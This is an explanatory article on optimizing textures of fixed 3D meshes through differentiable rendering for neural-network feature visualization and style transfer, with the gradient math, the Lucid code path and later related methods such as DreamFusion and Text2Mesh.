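# 3D Feature Visualization by Optimizing Textures through Differentiable Rendering

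## Feature visualization and textured 3D models

Feature visualization is a method for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one part of a trained network and uses optimization to construct an image that activates it strongly. In July 2018, Alexander Mordvintsev, Nicola Pezzotti, Ludwig Schubert and Chris Olah extended the method to 3D objects in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, an article in the online journal Distill. They kept an object's shape fixed, rendered the object from random viewpoints, and adjusted its surface colours until the rendered images activated the chosen part of the network.

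### Optimizing the image instead of the network

Training a vision network means adjusting its weights until it gives the right answers for a large set of images. Feature visualization uses the same optimization process but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead.

The procedure usually begins with an image of random noise. The network processes it, which gives the current activation of the part under study. Backpropagation, the calculation that also drives training, then yields the gradient of that activation with respect to the image. The gradient holds one number per pixel value, namely how fast the activation would change if that value rose slightly. Adding a small multiple of the gradient to the image raises the activation a little, and the cycle starts again. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write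 each step as

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

where xₜ is the image after t steps, a is the activation and ε is a step size that the researcher finds by trial.

Optimization starts from nothing, so in principle only patterns that raise the activation appear in the image. Searching a photo collection for the pictures with the highest activation would be simpler, but a photo can also contain things that didn't cause the activation. If the top photo shows a bird on a branch, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, nobody can tell from it whether the bird or the branch was responsible.

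What counts as a "part" depends on how the network is built. In a convolutional network, each layer applies a set of filters at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, another Distill article, describes a layer's output as a cube of numbers, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the filter. Each cell is a neuron, and the number in it is the neuron's activation. The neurons that apply the same filter at different positions make up a channel. A feature is whatever a neuron, a channel or a weighted combination of neurons responds to, such as a curve or a patch of fur.

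The optimization raises a number called the objective. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the usual choices. A neuron objective is the activation of a single cell of the cube. A channel objective combines one filter's activations at all positions, for instance by taking their mean. A layer objective is the sum of the squares of all activations in the layer. For a class such as "banana", the objective is the network's output for that class. Networks convert raw class scores into probabilities that sum to one, so the optimization can raise the probability of "banana" just by lowering the scores of other classes. Olah and his co-authors got better-looking images by optimizing the raw scores instead.

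The channel objective fills the whole image with copies of the same pattern. In a layer with 14 × 14 positions, a channel has 196 neurons, each responding to its own patch of the image. The patches overlap, so every pixel lies near the centre of several of them. If the filter responds to eyes, an image with one eye activates only a few of the neurons, while an image covered in eyes activates nearly all of them, so the mean activation is far higher. The repetition therefore comes from the objective and is not evidence that the network learned to detect rows of eyes.

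### From activation maximization to the 2017 recipe

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the idea as "activation maximization", which means finding the input that maximizes one unit's activation among all inputs of a fixed length. An image's length is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. If the length were not fixed, the optimization could raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. The method starts from uniform random pixels and, after each gradient step, rescales the image to the average length of the images in the dataset.

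Erhan and colleagues tried this on small networks trained on 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. For a given unit, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a highly non-convex function of the input and could have had many peaks. Some third-layer patterns resembled digits, and others showed corners. With 20 × 20 pixel patches, different starts led to different optima. They suspected that larger images were too varied for one image to describe a unit, though they thought convolutional networks might do better.

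By 2015 the method had reached large networks and a wide public. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in the Google blog post *Inceptionism*, optimized noise towards classes such as "banana" and found that this worked poorly until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. Their images for "dumbbell" included a muscular arm, perhaps because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without one. They also started from photographs and amplified whatever a chosen layer already detected. This amplification reinforces itself because the layer objective squares each activation. The derivative of a² is 2a, so a neuron with activation 3 has three times the weight in the image update of a neuron with activation 1, and a cloud that faintly resembles a bird turns into a bird. Two weeks later they released their code in a second post, *DeepDream* (2015), and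 the images became known by that name.

The central difficulty is that gradient ascent on a large network, without a constraint on neighbouring pixels, rarely produces a recognizable picture. Instead it produces high-frequency noise that strongly activates the target. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues includes an image of this kind that a standard classifier labels "bell pepper". Olah and colleagues traced part of the problem to layers that shrink the image by skipping or pooling positions, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they acknowledged that they did not fully understand the rest.

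Researchers have reduced the noise in several ways. Blurring the image or penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses noise directly but also weakens real edges. Using a generative model trained on photographs gives the most realistic results, but nobody can tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. Random transformation avoids this problem because it needs no generative model. The program slightly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step. Noise that works only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid of positions loses its effect after a shift of a few pixels, so the patterns that build up over many steps are those that still work after the image is shifted.

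These changes are small in *Feature Visualization*. At each of the 2,560 steps in a run, the program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by at most 5 percent, rotated it by at most 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. It stored the image as Fourier coefficients, the strengths of waves of different frequencies.

This recipe is still in use. *SALVE* (2025) starts from noise and applies random transformations to visualize features found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a layer's activity into simpler components. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses the Fourier version as its standard baseline, though in its experiments on recent networks that version produced repetitive images that were hard to interpret. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues,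 2026) lists activation maximization in its classification alongside dataset search and image generators steered by text prompts.

### Why the parameterization changes the result

A parameterization is the set of adjustable numbers from which a program computes the image. Pixel values are the obvious choice, but any other set works if the computation is differentiable, because backpropagation can then compute the gradient with respect to those numbers.

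*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* explains why the choice of parameterization can change the result, even though the objective is the same and a given image activates a channel equally strongly however it is stored. A different parameterization can make optimization easier, change the basins of attraction, add constraints, or make it possible to optimize something other than an image.

Optimization becomes easier because the parameterization changes the direction of each gradient step. Suppose the image x depends on parameters p through a matrix, x = Ap, and let g be the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to p is Aᵀg. A step of size ε in p moves the image by εAAᵀg, whereas a step on the pixels themselves moves it by εg. Both steps go uphill on the same objective, but they lead toward different images, and one path may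 be much shorter. In optimization, this is called preconditioning, and storing an image as suitably scaled Fourier coefficients is one example.

Olah and colleagues left open whether preconditioning only speeds up optimization or also changes the image it converges to. Their images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that optimization without preconditioning had not yet converged. But with all other regularization turned off, preconditioning seemed to reduce the noise by itself.

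When an objective has several optima, changing the parameterization can change which one the optimization reaches. Each optimum has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the optimization ends there, and a new parameterization can enlarge some basins and shrink others. The 2018 article illustrates this with two variables, x and y, that each minimize L(z) = (z² − 1)². The function has two minima, at z = 1 and z = −1, so the pair has four solutions: (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If x and y start at random and move independently, they end with the same sign about half the time.

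If the two variables share a parameter s, we can write them as x = s + u and y = s + v, where u and v are private. The derivative of L is L′(z) = 4z(z² − 1). A small descent step of size ε changes s by −ε(L′(x) + L′(y)), u by −εL′(x) and v by −εL′(y). The changes in s and v together move y by −ε(L′(x) + 2L′(y)), which now depends on the slope at x as well as the slope at y.

If x starts at 0.6 and y at −0.1, then L′(x) ≈ −1.54 and L′(y) ≈ 0.40. Without sharing, y first moves by −0.40ε, away from zero, and ends at −1 while x ends at 1. With sharing, y first moves by about +0.74ε and, if the steps are small, crosses zero and joins x at 1. All four solutions still exist and are as good as before, but more starting points lead to the two in which x and y have the same sign.

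Mordvintsev and his co-authors needed landmarks such as eyes to line up between frames in animations that blend from one neuron's image to another's. When they optimized each frame separately, the landmarks changed position from frame to frame. So they built every frame as the sum of a shared image, usually of lower resolution, and a full-resolution image specific to that frame, and the landmarks tended to line up. Their final version also penalized differences between neighbouring frames, so its alignment is not due to the shared image alone.

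A parameterization can also exclude some images altogether. For instance, if the parameters always produce a black border, the optimization finds the best image with a black border. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) changed only the parameterization and got two plainly different images with nearly the same score. They optimized Fourier coefficients against a frozen model that predicts human brain activity from video, targeting a brain region that responds to faces. A greyscale image reached a predicted activation of 0.339, and a colour image, with three times as many parameters, reached 0.343. Both contained facial features, but the colour image also had a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture. The comparison covers one brain region, and the researchers judged the images by eye.

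In the 3D method, the network still receives an ordinary flat picture, but the picture is a rendering of a solid object, and the adjustable numbers belong to the object. Each step uses a new random view because no single picture shows the whole object. The article also presents experiments with the shared parameterization; a compositional pattern producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that turns each position (x, y) into a colour; and semi-transparent images that store an opacity for every pixel.

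### Mesh, texture and UV map

Graphics programs usually store the shape of an object as a mesh, a collection of connected triangles whose corners are called vertices. A cardboard box needs only eight vertices and twelve triangles, two for each side. The colours are stored separately in a flat image, the texture, whose pixels are called texels.

A UV map records which part of a flat image goes where on the surface of a 3D object. The manual for Blender, a 3D graphics program, explains this with a cardboard box that is cut along its edges and laid flat on a poster. The poster is cut to the same outline and glued to the cardboard, and the box is folded up again with the poster covering it. The UV map is the record of how the flat cardboard lay on the poster. U and V are the horizontal and vertical directions on the poster, since X and Y already refer to directions in space.

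The map assigns each vertex a point (u, v) in the texture. To draw a triangle, the program fills it with the region of the texture between the points of its three vertices. If two vertices have the points (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.4), the midpoint of the edge between them takes its colour from (0.4, 0.4).

Unfolding can separate and distort parts of a surface. Two sides that meet at an edge of the box may lie far apart on the poster if that edge was cut. Whoever makes the map may also turn or resize each piece separately. Flattening a curved shape can distort it too, even with careful cutting. When Blender's manual flattens a dome into a disc, equal squares in the texture come out smaller at the base of the dome than at the top. A stripe that runs straight across the poster can therefore break off at one edge of the finished object, change direction on the next face and grow wider on another.

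## How a texture is optimized through rendered views

A UV map can break, rotate or stretch a pattern, so a flat image that strongly activates a channel may activate it only weakly once it covers an object. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* therefore optimizes the texture through rendered images of the textured object.

### An objective averaged over views

Let M be the mesh, z the adjustable numbers and T(z) the texture that the program computes from them. R(M, T(z), v) is the rendering of the textured object from camera position v, and a is the mean activation of the chosen channel. The method looks for the z that maximizes

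J(z) = 𝔼ᵥ[ a(R(M, T(z), v)) ]

where 𝔼ᵥ stands for the average over random camera positions. Only z changes during a run.

The program can't render every possible view, so at each step it samples one at random and follows the gradient for that view. A step that helps one view may hurt another, but the single-view gradients are right on average because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. For example, more red in one texel might raise the activation at a rate of 0.4 in a front view and lower it at a rate of 0.1 in a side view. If the two views are equally likely, the average rate is 0.15, so the texel becomes redder over many steps.

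A high average doesn't guarantee a high activation from every side. Two views with activations of 10 and 0 have the same average as two views with activations of 5 each, so both pairs give the same objective value.

### One step in order

The code for the method is part of Lucid, a neural network visualization library that runs on TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework. Lucid has two 3D notebooks (documents that combine code and explanation), one for feature visualization and one for style transfer, which repaints an object in the style of a given picture. The style-transfer notebook contains the full path from texture to rendering and back, but its numerical settings may differ from those in the feature visualization notebook.

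Each optimization step begins with z, the Fourier coefficients of waves that run across the whole texture. Lucid adds up the waves at each texel, then converts the sums to valid colours. The coefficients are random at first, so the first texture is noise.

*Optimization Visualization* (GitHub user ryanholbrook, 2021) adapts this part of the library. Before adding up the waves, the program multiplies each coefficient by 1/f, where f is the wave's frequency in cycles per texel. In a texture 1,024 texels wide, a wave that spans the texture once has a frequency of 1/1024 and a factor of 1,024. The finest horizontal wave has a frequency of 1/2 and a factor of 2. If both coefficients change by the same amount, the broad wave changes 512 times as much as the fine one. This scaling favours large areas of colour over fine noise.

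*Feature Visualization* gives a statistical reason for using waves. If neighbouring pixels are correlated in the same way at every position of an image, its Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated. A texture for a 3D object fits that assumption less well, because adjacent texels at the edge of one of its pieces may belong to distant parts of the object or to no part at all. Every wave crosses these edges, so a step that improves one piece can also change the piece beside it. Mordvintsev and his co-authors did not compare their textures with ones stored as plain texel values, so their work does not show how much this matters.

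The red, green and blue values in photographs are also correlated, since all three are high in bright areas and low in dark ones. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training images and instead optimized three uncorrelated colour values, which a matrix converts to red, green and blue. In ryanholbrook's version, the first value controls brightness by raising red, green and blue nearly equally. The second raises red and lowers blue, and the third raises red and blue and lowers green. The weights for brightness are about three times as large as those for the shift between red and blue. A sigmoid function then maps the resulting red, green and blue values to the range from 0 to 1. Lucid uses both the waves and the uncorrelated colours by default.

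Once the texture is ready, the program picks a random camera position and points the camera at the centre of the object's bounding box, the smallest box that encloses it. It renders the object from there and runs the network on the image to get the channel's activation. Backpropagation then computes a gradient for every pixel of the image, then for every texel, and finally for every coefficient. The optimizer adjusts the coefficients, and the next step starts with the updated texture and a new camera position.

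The random camera probably also suppresses noise, much as small random shifts do for flat images, because each view puts the texels at different places on the screen. The style-transfer notebook uses no other random transformation.

### Which part of the renderer is differentiable

To render an object, a program finds which point of the surface appears at each pixel and gives the pixel that point's colour. Lucid differentiates only the second step, the colour lookup.

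OpenGL, a widely used graphics interface, handles the geometry. For each pixel it supplies the texture coordinates u and v of the visible surface point, along with a coverage mask that is 1 where the object covers the pixel and 0 in the background. TensorFlow receives these numbers as fixed input, just as it would receive a photograph. It has no information about how they depend on the camera or the vertices, so it can't compute a gradient for either. It only evaluates

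pixel colour = mask × T(u, v)

where T(u, v) is a bilinear lookup, a weighted average of the four texels nearest to the point.

This formula has no term for lighting, so a patch of surface has the same colour whichever way it faces, and there are no shadows or highlights. The object's shape shows only in its outline against the black background and in how the surface patterns shrink and bend as the surface turns away from the camera.

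For a fixed mesh and camera, the weights in the lookup don't depend on the colours of the texture. If t is the list of all texel values and x the list of all pixel values, then

x = Bᵥt

where Bᵥ is a matrix with at most four nonzero entries per row for each colour. The rendering is linear in the texture, so doubling every texel value doubles every pixel value. If g is the gradient with respect to the pixels, the gradient with respect to the texels is Bᵥᵀg. Mordvintsev and his co-authors call this step a reverse UV mapping.

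The texture gradient is exact for the image the code renders. Gradients for vertex positions are harder to define, because moving a vertex slightly can abruptly switch a pixel at the outline from object to background. This problem doesn't arise when the shape is fixed.

The other parts of the chain are not linear. The sigmoid bends the relation between coefficients and texels, and the network bends the relation between pixels and activation. Backpropagation combines all the parts with the chain rule:

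∂a/∂z = (∂T/∂z)ᵀ Bᵥᵀ g

### The gradient of a single pixel

Suppose a pixel shows the surface point at position (256.25, 512.5) in the texture, measured in texels. The four nearest texels lie in columns 256 and 257 and rows 512 and 513. The point is a quarter of the way from column 256 to column 257, so the columns get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. It is halfway between the rows, so each row gets 0.5. Each texel's weight is its column weight times its row weight.

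Suppose the four texels have red values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixel's red value is 0.8.

| Texel (column, row) | Weight | Red value | Contribution to the pixel | Gradient for the texel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (256, 512) | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.3 |
| (256, 513) | 0.375 | 0.4 | 0.150 | 0.3 |
| (257, 512) | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
| (257, 513) | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.1 |

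The four texels' contributions add up to a red value of 0.4 for the pixel. In the backward pass, each texel receives the pixel's gradient multiplied by its weight from the forward pass, and the four shares add up to 0.8.

We can check the shares by raising each texel by one hundredth of its gradient, or 0.003, 0.003, 0.001 and 0.001. The pixel's red value then rises by 0.0025, so at a rate of 0.8 the activation should rise by 0.002. Multiplying each texel's change by its gradient and adding the results also gives 0.002.

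When several pixels use the same texel, their gradients add up. Suppose the next pixel shows the point (257.25, 512.5) and has a gradient of −0.4. Texel (257, 512) has a weight of 0.375 in that pixel, so it receives a gradient of −0.15. Adding the 0.1 from the first pixel gives −0.05. Making the texel slightly less red would therefore increase the activation, although the first pixel's gradient alone would have made it redder.

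The gradient passes from the texels back through the sigmoid, which multiplies it by s(1 − s), where s is the texel's current value. This factor is 0.25 when s is 0.5 but only 0.09 when s is 0.9, so values near the ends of the range respond less. After passing the gradients back through the colour mixing, the program compares their pattern across the texture with each wave. A coefficient gets a large gradient if the texels that should become brighter lie on the crests of its wave and those that should become darker lie in the troughs.

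A single view reaches only part of the texture. In the style-transfer notebook, the texture has 1,024 × 1,024 texels and the rendering has 512 × 512 pixels. The renderer looks up four texels per pixel, which makes 1,048,576 lookups for each colour, the same as the number of texels. One view could therefore reach every texel only if the object filled the frame, every texel belonged to a visible part of the surface, and no two pixels shared a texel. A solid object hides its far side, so the program needs many views to cover the surface.

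The views cover the texture unevenly. A patch that faces the camera fills more pixels than the same patch at a slant, and an exposed part such as an ear appears in more views than a deep fold. Every pixel contributes a gradient, so exposed parts have more influence on the objective.

Mordvintsev and his co-authors write that the texture can have an arbitrarily high resolution, because its detail doesn't depend on the number of triangles in the mesh. In practice, the size of the rendering limits the useful detail. When many texels fall within one screen pixel, the rendering can't show the fine patterns they form, so the network can't detect them. A more detailed texture then requires larger renderings or a closer camera.

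### Why patterns continue across the cuts

When Mordvintsev and his co-authors wrapped a flat optimized image around an object, the result had visible seams, and its patterns were uneven in direction and size.

The seams appear because texels that touch on the surface can be far apart in the flat image. For example, texels at (100, 700) and (900, 50) might lie on opposite sides of a cut and touch on the finished object. When the program optimizes the flat image, a neuron that responds to a small patch never receives both texels together, so nothing makes the patterns line up across the cut.

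The two texels can land on adjacent pixels in a rendering, where a single neuron responds to both. If that neuron responds to eyes and half an eye has formed on one side of the cut, completing the eye on the other side raises the activation. The gradient is then propagated from the pixels back to both places in the texture. As a result, the colours on the two sides form one pattern, even though the cut remains in the UV map.

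The colour lookup corrects for direction in a similar way. If the UV map stores one piece of the surface turned by 90 degrees, the lookup turns it back before the network receives the picture, so a pattern that looks upright on the object forms sideways in the texture. The lookup also corrects for size. If one piece has half as many texels per centimetre of surface as its neighbour, an eye of the same size on the object is half as many texels wide there.

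Rendering only guarantees that the program scores the pattern as it appears on the screen. The camera determines whether patterns also share one upright direction across the object. If the camera also rolled randomly around its line of sight, every pattern would appear at every angle, so an upright eye would have no advantage over a tilted one.

Some texels never appear in any view, either because they lie in the gaps between pieces, where no triangle uses them, or because other parts of the object always hide them. The objective doesn't depend on their colours, so their gradient is zero. According to the style-transfer notebook, these areas still show the random pattern from the start of the run.

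Every Fourier coefficient affects the whole texture, so changes to the broad waves can shift the colours of hidden areas too, but no part of the objective gives those areas a pattern of their own. One exercise in the notebook is to turn them black by adding a penalty on the mean of the whole texture. That penalty would be the only direct influence on a hidden texel, while on a visible texel it would compete with the gradient from the network.

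### The debt to adversarial examples

Mordvintsev and his co-authors compare their technique to earlier work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network misclassify them. An altered image often loses its effect when the camera moves or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok addressed this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) by maximizing the average log-probability of a chosen wrong class over many random transformations of the input, a method they named Expectation over Transformation.

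For 3D objects, the adjustable input was the texture, and the transformations included changes of viewpoint. The team printed a turtle with an optimized texture, and a standard image classifier labelled it "rifle" in most photographs from different viewpoints. This is good evidence that a texture optimized by averaging over simulated views can keep its effect on a network outside the simulation.

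Feature visualization optimizes the texture for a chosen feature instead of the wrong class. Athalye and colleagues kept the new texture close to the original so that people would still recognize an ordinary turtle, whereas Mordvintsev and his co-authors started from noise and let the texture take any form. Athalye and colleagues also simulated changes in lighting and errors in the printed colours, because their texture had to work on a physical object. The rendering code in Lucid's style-transfer notebook simulates neither.

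### The state of the code

Lucid is no longer under development. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists its repository as archived and read-only, with the last change on 6 February 2023. The library depends on an old version of TensorFlow, and its maintainers state in the README that they don't support TensorFlow 2. They describe Lucid as research code that volunteers maintain.

Lucent adapts Lucid to PyTorch, another machine learning framework, but covers only part of the original. The list in Lucent's *Notebook Library* includes style transfer, feature inversion and interactions between neurons, but no notebook for 3D textures. PyTorch users can rebuild the method from standard parts, because PyTorch has a differentiable bilinear lookup and any renderer that outputs UV coordinates and a coverage mask can supply the geometry.

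## The 2018 results and the 3D methods before and after them

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* demonstrates the method on the Stanford bunny, a 3D test model by Greg Turk and Marc Levoy. An interactive figure lets readers turn the bunny, zoom in and unfold it into its flat texture.

Mordvintsev and his co-authors compared a flat image pasted onto the bunny with a texture optimized through renderings. The pasted image had seams and uneven patterns. They report that the optimized texture had no seams and that its patterns shared one orientation. They make no claim about size, but the patterns were probably similar in size too, because the camera's distance hardly changes. In the style-transfer notebook, it varies only between 10 and 12 units, which changes the width of a pattern on the screen by about a fifth at most.

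The evidence for these results is visual, with no activation scores, user study or timing comparison. Pictures are mostly enough to judge seams, since readers can see whether a pattern breaks off at a cut. But they don't show how much more strongly the second texture activates the channel. A simple test would be to render both textures from the same new camera positions and compare the channel's mean activation.

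### Style transfer and the memory of earlier views

To repaint an object in the style of a painting, the program renders each random view twice, once with the object's original texture and once with the texture it is optimizing. It then changes the texture to lower the sum of a content loss and a style loss.

The content loss compares the network's activations for the two renderings position by position. If the original texture has an eye at some spot, the new texture has to keep something there that activates the network in a similar way. The style loss compares the new rendering with the painting but ignores position. It uses Gram matrices, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge introduced to style transfer in 2015. For channels i and j of a layer with N positions, the entry of the Gram matrix is

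Gᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₚ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p)

where aᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at position p. Suppose a layer has four positions, and a channel for swirls has activations of 1, 0, 1 and 0. If a channel for yellow has the same activations, the entry for the pair is 0.5. If yellow has activations of 0, 1, 0 and 1, the entry is 0. Shuffling the positions of both channels in the same way changes neither result. The matrix therefore records which features occur together, but not where.

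This causes a problem on a 3D object. Suppose the painting has an entry of 0.5 for swirls and yellow, while one side of the bunny has 1 and the other has 0. The average matches the painting, but neither view does, so the program removes yellow swirls from the first side and adds them to the second. With Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the style picture, stars appeared in every view.

Mordvintsev and his co-authors got results they found more pleasing by keeping a moving average of the Gram matrices from recent views:

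Ḡ ← 0.95 Ḡ + 0.05 Gᵥ

Here Gᵥ is the matrix for the current view. The style loss compares Ḡ with the painting's matrix, so a side without stars is acceptable if other recent views have enough of them. With a decay of 0.95, the latest 14 views carry about half the total weight.

The current view contributes only 5 percent to the average, so ordinary backpropagation would also shrink its gradient to 5 percent. To avoid this, the program computes the loss from Ḡ but passes the gradient back to Gᵥ at full strength. Rendering several views at every step could also balance the style across the object, but it needs more memory.

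The notebook runs InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, on the renderings. It optimizes the textures with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, at a learning rate of 0.05. A run takes 400 steps by default and 800 in the loop that exports models for interactive figures. The style loss uses six layers, and the content loss uses one.

InceptionV1 was an unusual choice for style transfer, which almost always used variants of another classifier, VGG, because results with other networks looked poor. Mordvintsev and his co-authors suspected that checkerboard patterns in the gradient partly caused this. They got appealing results from InceptionV1, which had otherwise failed, by storing the image as Fourier coefficients with uncorrelated colours.

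On the finished bunny, the eyes stayed in place but became star-like swirls with the Van Gogh and abstract shapes with a Kandinsky. The fur kept a warm orange undertone from the original texture, although *The Starry Night* has mostly cold colours. The team also 3D-printed a bunny in full-colour sandstone, in the style of a work by Fernand Léger, which shows that the textures work outside the program that made them. Unlike the adversarial turtle, the print was not a test of how a network classifies photographs of the object.

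### Changing the shape as well

A 3D version of DeepDream was published eight months before the Distill article. In *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer*, Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017) changed both the texture and the vertices of a mesh to amplify what a layer of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) detected in it. They ran 1,000 steps, with four random views per step. A nose and eyes emerged on a bunny's face. A teapot's spout expanded into a bird's face, and the teapot's body came to resemble a bus.

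Moving vertices requires solving a problem that the 2018 method avoids. Ordinary rasterization gives a pixel a triangle's colour if the pixel's centre lies inside the triangle. Moving a vertex slightly usually doesn't change which centres lie inside, so the pixel's colour stays the same and its derivative is zero. When an edge crosses the centre, the colour jumps and has no derivative.

Suppose a pixel has a grey value of 0.2 and lies just outside a triangle with a value of 0.8. A vertex has to move 3 pixels to the right before the triangle's edge reaches the pixel's centre. Kato and colleagues treat the colour as if it changed evenly over that distance, which gives a derivative of (0.8 − 0.2)/3 = 0.2 per pixel of movement. They use this derivative only if brightening the pixel would lower the loss. Otherwise they set the gradient to zero, because moving the bright triangle over the pixel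 would not help. For a pixel already inside the triangle, they add the derivatives for movement to the left and to the right.

The rendered image stays sharp because it still comes from ordinary rasterization. The gradient is only an approximation, but it gives each vertex a useful direction to move in.

Fixing the shape let Mordvintsev and his co-authors use an exact gradient and a standard renderer, and produce more detailed textures than Kato and colleagues. Kato and colleagues gave each triangle its own block of 4 × 4 × 4 colour values, so the number of triangles limited the detail of the texture in their experiments.

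In return, they gave up any information the shape might have provided. On a fixed teapot, the program can paint a beak on the spout but can't reshape the spout into one. If a channel responds to pointed ears, the program can't change the outline of the researcher's chosen mesh to include them. The 2018 article suggests optimizing vertex positions, material and reflectance as future work, and studies from 2025 have taken up shape and material.

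By contrast, *Paparazzi* (Liu, Tao and Jacobson, 2018) edits only the shape. A user picks an ordinary image filter, and the program applies it to random renderings of the object. A differentiable renderer then carries the changes back to the vertex positions. The method is meant for editing surfaces, not for studying a network. Both projects use random renderings, but that alone is not evidence that either influenced the other.

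### Later tests of the method

*StyleMesh* (Höllein, Johnson and Nießner, 2021) repaints 3D scans of whole rooms and describes its texture optimization as similar to the 2018 method. The paper reports that rooms cause two problems that matter less for a single object. Some surfaces are close to the camera and others are far away, so large and small patterns end up side by side. Many walls are also at a steep slant to the camera, which stretches the patterns painted on them. At 75 degrees from face-on, a wall appears at about a quarter of its width, so a pattern that looks round on the screen is nearly four times as long as it is wide on the wall.

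Höllein and colleagues correct the sizes by rendering distant parts at a higher resolution. They limit the stretching by giving slanted pixels less weight and optimizing fine detail only where the surface roughly faces the camera.

They also measured consistency in ten scanned scenes. They took two frames from a camera's path through the room, projected the later one back to the earlier viewpoint, and compared the two. Besides the texture methods, they tested a method by Huang and colleagues that draws each view with a neural network.

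| Method | Difference after 2 frames | Difference after 20 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 4.873 | 7.207 |
| Kato and colleagues | 1.565 | 2.165 |
| *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* | 1.396 | 1.723 |
| Höllein and colleagues | 1.225 | 1.566 |

The three methods that store a texture did far better, as expected, because a stored texel keeps its colour when the camera moves. The smaller differences among the three are harder to interpret. The score measures consistency, not quality, so a plain grey room would score almost perfectly.

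The 2018 method did worse in a user study, though the study tested a changed version of it. In *Surface-aware Mesh Texture Synthesis with Pre-trained 2D CNNs*, Kovács, Hermosilla and Raidou (2024) asked 30 people to rank four methods by how closely their results matched an example image. On average, 0.5 percent of the participants ranked the 2018 method first and 57.6 percent ranked it last, while 64.3 percent put the team's own method first. That method runs the network directly on the surface and needs no renderings.

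Kovács and colleagues had replaced InceptionV1 with VGG-19 to treat all four methods alike, and they acknowledge that this may explain the poor results. Their study is therefore little evidence of how well the original method works. They also timed the changed version, while the 2018 article gives no timing. A marble texture on the bunny took 43 minutes and 32 seconds to make and used about 6.1 gigabytes of graphics memory. Their own method took almost 4 minutes longer but needed only 2.4 gigabytes.

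More broadly, they criticize any method that works through renderings, because it is hard to find camera positions that show every surface well when an object has many holes or overlapping parts.

### From a feature to a text prompt

*DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022), the best-known work to adopt the 2018 terminology, creates 3D objects from text. It cites Mordvintsev and colleagues for the term "differentiable image parameterization" and defines it as a differentiable generator g that turns parameters θ into an image x = g(θ). In *DreamFusion*, θ holds the weights of a neural radiance field, a small network that gives a colour and a density for every point in space, and g is the renderer. The method uses no mesh or UV map, and optimization changes the shape as well as the colours.

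A text-to-image diffusion model takes the place of the feature objective. Such a model learns to remove noise from pictures, guided by a description. At each step the program renders a random view and adds noise ε to it. The model then predicts the noise from the noisy picture and the text prompt. The difference between the prediction ε̂ and the true noise indicates how the rendering should change to fit the prompt better. The gradient for the parameters is

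∇L = 𝔼[ w(t) (ε̂ − ε) ∂x/∂θ ]

where t is the noise level and w(t) a weight. The factor ∂x/∂θ does the same job as the path from pixels back to texture coefficients in the 2018 method. The factor (ε̂ − ε) replaces the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels.

Poole and colleagues use the model's prediction directly, because backpropagating through the diffusion model was expensive and worked badly at low noise levels.

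Because the shape was no longer fixed, the system could satisfy a prompt for a squirrel by drawing one on a flat surface. To prevent this, Poole and colleagues made the object entirely white at random steps and lit it from one side, so that only its shape could produce the picture.

The influence here is documented but limited. Poole and colleagues adopted the term and the general framework, and they compare their procedure to DeepDream, but they developed the new objective themselves. *Text-to-3D using Gaussian Splatting* (2023) also uses the term to explain how DreamFusion works.

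*Text2Mesh*, by Michel, Bar-On and colleagues, resembles the 2018 method more closely, but its documented predecessor is the renderer by Kato and colleagues, which it cites. The system starts from a given mesh and optimizes rendered views to match a text prompt, as scored by CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture fits a description. A small network assigns each vertex a colour and a slight displacement, so the system needs no UV map. One object takes less than 25 minutes on a single graphics processor.

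Michel and colleagues had the same problem as early work on feature visualization. Simply maximizing the CLIP score produced noisy surfaces that scored well. To prevent this, they use familiar remedies, computing the colours with a network that favours smooth patterns and randomly cropping and distorting the renderings.

### Optimization per object since 2023

All these methods start from scratch for every new object. *Mesh Neural Cellular Automata* (2023), by Pajouheshgar, Xu, Mordvintsev and colleagues, avoids this. Each vertex is a cell that repeatedly uses a very small neural network to update its colour and other values from those of its neighbours. The team trained the network on a sphere, but because it uses only local information, it can texture other meshes in real time.

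UV maps of intricate objects often lead to seams, distortions and overlapping regions, so the team avoided them. Mordvintsev worked on both this project and the 2018 method, but otherwise they share little besides the problem they address.

Faster methods now exist for text prompts as well. *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (Perla, Zhang and Mahdavi-Amiri, 2026) reports that optimizing one object often takes tens of minutes. Many newer systems use a diffusion model to paint the object view by view and copy the colours onto the texture, and one of them finishes in 3 seconds. Other systems generate all views together or produce the whole texture directly.

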